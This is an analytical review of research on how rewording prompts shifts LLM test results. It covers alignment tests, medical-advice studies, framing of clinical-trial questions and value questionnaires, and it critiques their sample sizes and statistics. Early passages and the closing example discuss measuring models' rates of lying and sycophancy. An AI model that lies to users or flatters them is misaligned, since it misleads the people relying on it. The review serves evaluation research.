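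The group used only two base prompts each for honesty and persuasion, and three for sycophancy, so that they could run the tests repeatedly. They ran each base prompt 20 times and each variation four times. The results didn't support their expectations that larger models would be steadier or that changes of tone would matter more than typos. Most effects that appeared in one model or test didn't appear in the others.

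The small samples could explain much of this. On the honesty test, each model gave eight replies per variation and 40 for the baseline. If a model's true rate of lying is 50 per cent, the difference between the two measured rates has a standard error of about 19 points. A shift would have to reach about 38 points to stand out from chance variation, so the test could easily miss real shifts of 10 or 20 points. Many baseline scores were also close to 0 or 1, so they had little room to move in one direction.

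Framing a prompt as hypothetical consistently increased sycophancy. More capable models changed less, but this trend came largely from the weaker Llama models. With 26 variations and three tests, about four of the 78 average effects would look significant by chance at the usual 5 per cent threshold, and the group acknowledged that it might be cherry-picking. The hypothetical-framing effect is worth testing in a larger study, which should also check whether the hypothetical version warrants a different reply.

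The group also compared these changes with the noise floor, which is how much results change when the same prompt is repeated. On the sycophancy test, nearly all the models changed more after a rewording than after a repeat. Most also did on the other two tests, but less clearly. The comparison is fair only if both sides average the same number of replies. If the true rate is 50 per cent, the mean of four yes-or-no results is off by about 19 percentage points on average, while the mean of 20 is off by about 9. Averaging four replies for each rewording but 20 for each repeat would therefore make rewording seem to matter even if it had no effect.

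The group concluded that alignment tests should routinely use more varied prompts. They argue mainly that a tester who uses only one wording can't tell a real tendency from an effect of that wording. This is a good reason to vary prompts, even though their own data can't show how large the problem is. But the 26 rewordings cover only two situations. Each model gave 248 replies on the honesty test, which would have been enough to cover 62 situations with two wordings of each and two replies to each wording.

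### Changes to a patient's message

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues at MIT (2025) used many more base prompts to study medical advice. They took 61 questions from cancer patients, with case summaries written by GPT-4, and 147 posts from a medical forum on Reddit. (These add up to 208 cases, but the paper elsewhere gives a total of 225.) They left out conditions tied to one sex, such as prostate cancer, so that changing the patient's gender shouldn't affect the advice.

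The researchers tested GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and Palmyra-Med, a medical model. Each model replied to every message three times at a temperature of 0.7. Llama 3 8B then extracted the answers to three questions from each reply: whether the patient should manage the problem at home, whether they should visit a clinician, and whether they should get a test or other medical resource.

The researchers changed the messages in nine ways. They used simple rules for five of the changes, including typos at 3 per cent of character positions and extra spaces or line breaks at 1.5 per cent. In one published example, the typos affected four of 30 words, close to the lowest rate in Zhao and colleagues' tests. The researchers used Llama 3 8B for the other four changes, which were to swap the patient's gender, remove it, make the language uncertain ("I think I've developed a rash") or make it colourful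 ("Oh god, I've developed a rash").

The table shows how often the advice about managing at home changed, in percentage points above the noise floor. The researchers measured the noise floor by resampling the replies to the original messages and counting how often the advice changed.

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Changed to less care | Wrongly changed to less care |
|---|---|---|---|
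| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lowercase | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |

The last column uses only the cases for which the researchers had clinicians' answers, so its values can exceed those in the column before it. Less care means telling patients to manage at home when the model had previously told them not to. Typos made the advice less consistent without clearly pushing it towards less care, while lowercase text mostly did push it towards less care. Advice about visiting a clinician was steadier, changing by 0.9 to 5.4 points.

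Swapping the gender had only a slightly larger effect than removing capital letters, and each figure had a margin of error of 2 to 3 points, so the result doesn't show that the models responded to gender in particular. Gourabathina and colleagues describe the changes as general brittleness and don't claim that any one edit will reliably push the advice in one direction. The edits were also imperfect. In the published example of removing a patient's gender, "Gender: Female" became "Gender: male".

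A second check at temperature zero is hard to interpret because the researchers' table seems to conflict with their assumption that the unedited prompts would always give the same advice. They reported that the edits changed the advice in 24 per cent of cases, but the table also gives 24 per cent for the baseline, and 24.8 per cent for typos. If the table is right, typos added 0.8 percentage points.

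They also tested diagnosis on 1,333 cases, most of them based on medical exam questions. Seven of the edits each lowered accuracy by roughly 7 per cent. The average drop was nearly the same in long conversations (7.6 per cent) as when the model received the whole case at once (7.5 per cent), although the researchers conclude that conversation makes the problem worse.

### Differences between women and men

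After most edits, the models changed their advice about visiting a clinician more often for women than for men, and more often wrongly told women that they didn't need a visit. When the edit added spaces, the models made about 7 per cent more errors for female patients.

These comparisons are between people with different illnesses, which could explain some of the gap. A fairer test would send male and female versions of each message, add the same spaces to both and compare the advice. The prompts with extra spaces also need checking, because the published example has the stray word "male" in a woman's message. This may be a typesetting error, but if the word was in the prompts, the edit changed more than the spacing.

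The researchers also removed the gender markers, asked each model to guess the patient's gender, and found similar gaps when they grouped patients by those guesses. No model guessed correctly more than 60 per cent of the time. Each guess depended on the rest of the message, including the illness, so these gaps don't show that the guess itself influenced the advice.

### Comparing models with clinicians

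If clinicians also change their advice after an edit, the edit may have changed something relevant. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) asked 36 medical students and four models the three treatment questions, using 800 original and edited texts. They conclude that changes to gender and style affected the models more than the students.

Their evidence is a measure called mutual information, which shows how well the answer to the original text predicts the answer to the edited one. It is low when answers change often, but also when nearly all the answers are the same:

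| Respondent | Recommends managing at home | Answers that change | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 2% of cases | None | 0.14 bits |
| Students | 50% of cases | 20% | 0.28 bits |

The students in this made-up example score higher although only their answers change. The real models recommended managing at home in very few cases, so this effect could explain at least part of their low score on that question. Counting the changed answers and comparing them with a rerun would avoid the problem.

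The students changed their advice more than the models did when given a summary of a conversation between two AI systems instead of the original case. With the summaries, the students recommended home management over 30 per cent more often. If the summaries left out important symptoms, the students' change was reasonable, and the models may have changed less because they failed to detect the difference.

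*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compares physicians with five models on the same three questions. The physicians' accuracy was 85 to 94 per cent on the original messages and fell by at most 2.4 points when the gender cues changed. Changes of tone affected them more. For the models, changes of tone lowered accuracy by an average of 18.5 points for Qwen, 15.4 for DeepSeek, 10.9 for GPT-4o and 8.2 for Llama, but only 2.4 for MedGemma, a medical model from Google. Since tone also affected the physicians, not all of a model's drop should count as brittleness. If physicians lost 5 points on reworded messages and a model lost 15, the extra 10 would be a better estimate of the model's brittleness than the full 15.

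### Opposite questions about the same evidence

Another way to decide whether a response should change is to give the model fixed evidence. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, summaries of clinical trials with a question worded positively, such as "How effective is X for Y?", or negatively, such as "How ineffective is X for Y?" The trials supported the same conclusion under either wording. A judging model then classified the treatment effect given in each reply as an increase in the outcome, a decrease, no change or uncertain.

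Replies to the positive and negative questions agreed 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 76.2 per cent for two replies to the same positive question. Framing therefore added about 4 percentage points of disagreement to a baseline of almost 24. The difference is highly significant, but most of the inconsistency would have occurred without any change of wording.

Even the 4 points may not come entirely from the contrast between the two framings. If negative questions produce more varied replies, that would also lower agreement. Asking each negative question twice would test this. The framing effect was stronger in longer conversations where the user kept pressing the same view, and it was about the same for technical and plain language.

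### Value questionnaires

Questionnaires about values have no correct answers. GYROval, a benchmark by Didenko and colleagues, has 224 short dilemmas, each with two reasonable options. Half the items contrast religious with secular values, and the other half contrast obedience with personal freedom. A model's score is the share of its answers on the secular or freedom side. The researchers tested 20 models and varied the topic and the model's role. They also tested 11 of the models with a Russian translation and at a second temperature.

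GYROval doesn't reword its items within a language, so the translation is its closest test of changed wording. Scores moved by an average of 2.9 points on the freedom scale and 3.6 on the secular scale, and none of the 22 changes was significant after correction for multiple tests. The models' ranking also stayed similar.

Scores varied much more with the role. When the models judged someone else's behaviour, 79.7 per cent of their answers were on the secular or freedom side, compared with 57.3 per cent when they acted on a user's behalf. But each role has its own dilemmas, so differences between the dilemmas may explain some of this gap. The variation between roles also differed by model. On the freedom scale, DeepSeek v3.2's scores for the four roles were within 7 points of each other, while GigaChat 2 Max's spanned 46 points.

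Didenko and colleagues emphasise that the ranking of the models was more stable than their scores. That stability could partly reflect a tendency to favour whichever option appears in a particular position. The secular or freedom option came second in 129 of the 141 items where an automatic check could identify it, and the main runs never swapped the options, so a model that favours the second option would look more secular in every role and language. A pilot found no substantial order effect, but its records do not include the number of items or models. Running every item in both orders would show whether position preference contributed to the stable ranking.

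Other studies they cite show stronger effects of wording. Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models 29 psychological questionnaires, which often include opposite statements such as "I enjoy parties" and "I avoid parties". People who agree more with one statement usually agree less with its opposite, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.82. For the models, the correlations were between 0.61 and 0.81, so models that agreed more with one statement also tended to agree more with its opposite. A high sociability score could therefore mean only that the model tends to agree with whatever statement it is given.

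Rewording items doesn't necessarily make a questionnaire more reliable. Nguyen and Ahmad found that returning to the original survey wording reduced the noise-to-signal ratio of their least stable item from 1.45 to 0.95. New wording can help rule out memorised answers, but it can also make an item less clear.

### What a shift says about the model

If a harmless rewording changes a score by more than the noise floor, the score for one wording can't measure the model's disposition, meaning its tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations. This is a limitation of the test. If the shift disappears with another judge or when the answer options are swapped, it may not be evidence about the model's honesty or values.

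A shift that remains after those checks and appears across many base prompts is evidence about the model, and its direction matters. In *PARSE*, Lacalamita tested film recommendations, where a different answer isn't necessarily worse. In three models, typos and dialect moved the recommendations towards higher-rated, more generic films. Because the changes followed a pattern instead of going randomly in both directions, they suggest that the models tend to treat people differently because of how they write.

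A tendency can also depend on the situation. A model may always be honest as an adviser but always lie when negotiating for a user. Averaging its rates of lying in the two roles would hide this difference, so the tester should report them separately.

When prompts describe the same situation in different words, the average rate across wordings estimates how often users will see the behaviour, if the wordings resemble real use. Suppose a model lies in 5 per cent of its replies under each of nine wordings and 60 per cent under a tenth. If all ten are equally common, users will see a lie in 10.5 per cent of replies. A developer deciding whether the model is safe to release would also need to know about the 60 per cent rate, and to check that it wasn't due to chance by running the tenth wording again on new prompts.
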